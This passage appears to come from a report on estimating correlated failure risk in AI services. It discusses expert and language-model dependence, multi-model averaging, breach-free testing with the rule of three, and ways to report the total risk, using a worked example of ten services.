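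*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that discussion makes experts less independent. Discussion may still improve their estimates, for instance by correcting an expert who has misread a question. But if five experts change their answers after hearing the same argument, their changes reflect only one argument. The paper proposes grouping experts by their reasoning, so that a large group with similar reasons doesn't dominate the result.

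Correcting for dependence is also difficult. Kallen and Cooke used a copula to combine the eight nuclear experts' estimates and got a narrow range that matched the known answers poorly. It scored 0.0001 for calibration, compared with 0.15 when the experts were weighted equally.

Workshop participants considered three sources of estimates:

- Specialists know their field, but few of them also understand how AI is changing it.
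- Skilled general forecasters are easier to find and sometimes do as well as specialists, but it is unclear whether this holds for highly technical questions.
- Language models that play the part of experts are cheap, but their estimates depend on their training data and are hard to check.

Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using language models to estimate risk, because the models have much the same design as the systems they assess. Models from different companies may not be independent of each other either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, and six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, raised this to 3.8. Mixing models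 of different ability might also help with risk estimates, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Several models, and nothing to check them against

The workshop participants largely agreed that AI risk needs several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise if models with different assumptions give similar results. If the results differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter most.

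Agreement between models is good evidence only if they don't share their inputs. All five probability models of the ten services give an expected loss of $10 million a year, but only because they all start from the same ten estimates of 1%. If those estimates are too low, the expected loss is too low in all five models.

Averaging the models is a reasonable way to include uncertainty, but the weights are hard to choose. Weather forecasters get new results every day, so they can give more weight to models that have predicted well. Nobody has a comparable record for joint AI failures. With equal weights, the average probability of five or more failures across the five models is about 0.00097, almost twice the owner's limit. More than 60% of that comes from the correlated t copula.

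A more detailed model is not necessarily better, partly because each added input may be correlated with the others. Five uncertain inputs have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra parameters for dependence can add so much uncertainty that they defeat their purpose. They also note that models of selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, which is a poor basis for deciding that a system is safe.

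Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. The workshop paper suggests checking individual parts. Researchers can give beginners an AI model, measure how much better they do at a hacking task, and compare the result with what the risk model assumed. Assessors can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, and keep a list of assumptions to revisit when, for example, a much more capable AI model comes out. These checks can find errors in the parts, but most of them provide little evidence about how often rare failures coincide.

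### How many years would a test take?

If a breach has probability p each year, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n years without a breach, the 95% upper limit on the yearly probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. By this rule, showing that the yearly probability is within the owner's limit of 0.0005 would take 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 years without a breach, as mentioned earlier. If one breach occurred, it would take about 9,500 years.

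Thirty years without a breach would give an upper limit of about 10%, which is 200 times what the owner allows. It would also do little to distinguish between the models, because even under the correlated t copula, the most pessimistic of the five, the services have a 91% chance of going 30 years without one.

Ten years of records from 600 similar companies amount to 6,000 years of experience only if the companies' failures are independent. If all 600 use one base model, a fault could hit them all in the same year, and their records might be little more informative than ten years of records from one company.

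The system must also stay the same. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that a failure-free record supports a claim about future reliability only if the software has not been updated, past conditions of use match future ones, and the operators would have noticed every failure. An AI service whose base model changes several times a year doesn't meet the first requirement.

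In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli show how misleading a test without failures can be. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the versions are independent, the system fails about three times in 10 billion hours. If two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often, but a 100-year test would probably find no joint failure.

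Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on smaller and more common disasters. The owner of the ten services could count the years in which at least two fail. This can reveal a general tendency to fail together, but not a rare fault that stops everything. Two or more services fail in about one year in 234 if they are independent, and in about one in 224 with a beta factor of 0.1. The owner couldn't tell these two rates apart, yet five or more failures are about 40,000 times as likely with the beta factor.

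### Ways to report the total

An assessor can report the same analysis in several ways.

| Format | Result for the ten services | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.00025 for five or more failures, from the Gaussian copula | Gives no sign that another model puts it at 0.003 |
| Range across models | 0.000000024 to 0.003 | Doesn't show which values are more likely |
| Bounds under unknown dependence | 0 to 0.02 | Too wide for most decisions |
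| Curve of loss against probability | A probability for each size of loss | Depends on the chosen model and doesn't name causes |
| Number with its named shared causes | 0.001, almost all from a base-model fault that stops all ten services | Leaves out causes nobody has identified |

Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice also lets providers express risk as a score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact, or a probability distribution. They add that there is little guidance on how to show uncertainty clearly.

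A curve is especially useful for spotting a shared cause:

| Yearly loss of at least | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | Fault tree, beta factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| $500 million | 1 year in 4,000 | 1 year in 1,000 |
| $700 million | 1 year in 58,000 | 1 year in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 year in 14 million | 1 year in 1,000 |

The probability of a loss falls quickly as its size increases under the Gaussian copula, but hardly changes between $500 million and $1 billion under the fault tree, because a single fault causes nearly all losses of that size. Naming that fault also shows the owner what to fix, which the curve alone doesn't.

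### The case for one number, and the case against

The owner has to either keep the services running or stop them. A range from 0.000000024 to 0.003 includes the limit of 0.0005, so someone still has to choose a single number from the range to compare with the limit before the owner can decide.

Vague language can also hide risk. A company could call a risk "low" before and after its probability rises tenfold, but a number would show the change. A single number can include doubt about the analysis, as the figure of 11 in a million does.

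A single figure can look more precise than it is. The figure of 0.00025 assumes a correlation of exactly 0.3, and at about 0.36 the company would exceed the limit. The same figure can also reflect very different states of knowledge. Suppose two groups of services each have a probability of 0.0004 for five or more failures. Good evidence supports that figure for the first group, but for the second there is a 96% chance that the true value is almost zero and a 4% chance that it is 0.01. Both groups pass, but the owner should pay for more research on the second because its true risk could be 20 times the limit.

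A single number is also easy to manipulate. The average of the five models is 0.00097, which fails the owner's rule. If the company drops the correlated t copula, perhaps arguing that it is too pessimistic, the average of the other four is 0.00046 and the company passes without falsifying anything. Workshop participants wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge developers' models, and said that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it.

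A company can also manipulate a range by choosing which models to include. It has less freedom to manipulate the bounds under unknown dependence, because they are calculated from the ten separate probabilities alone. But the upper bound of 0.02 is 40 times the owner's limit, so a rule based on it would reject the services even if they failed independently.
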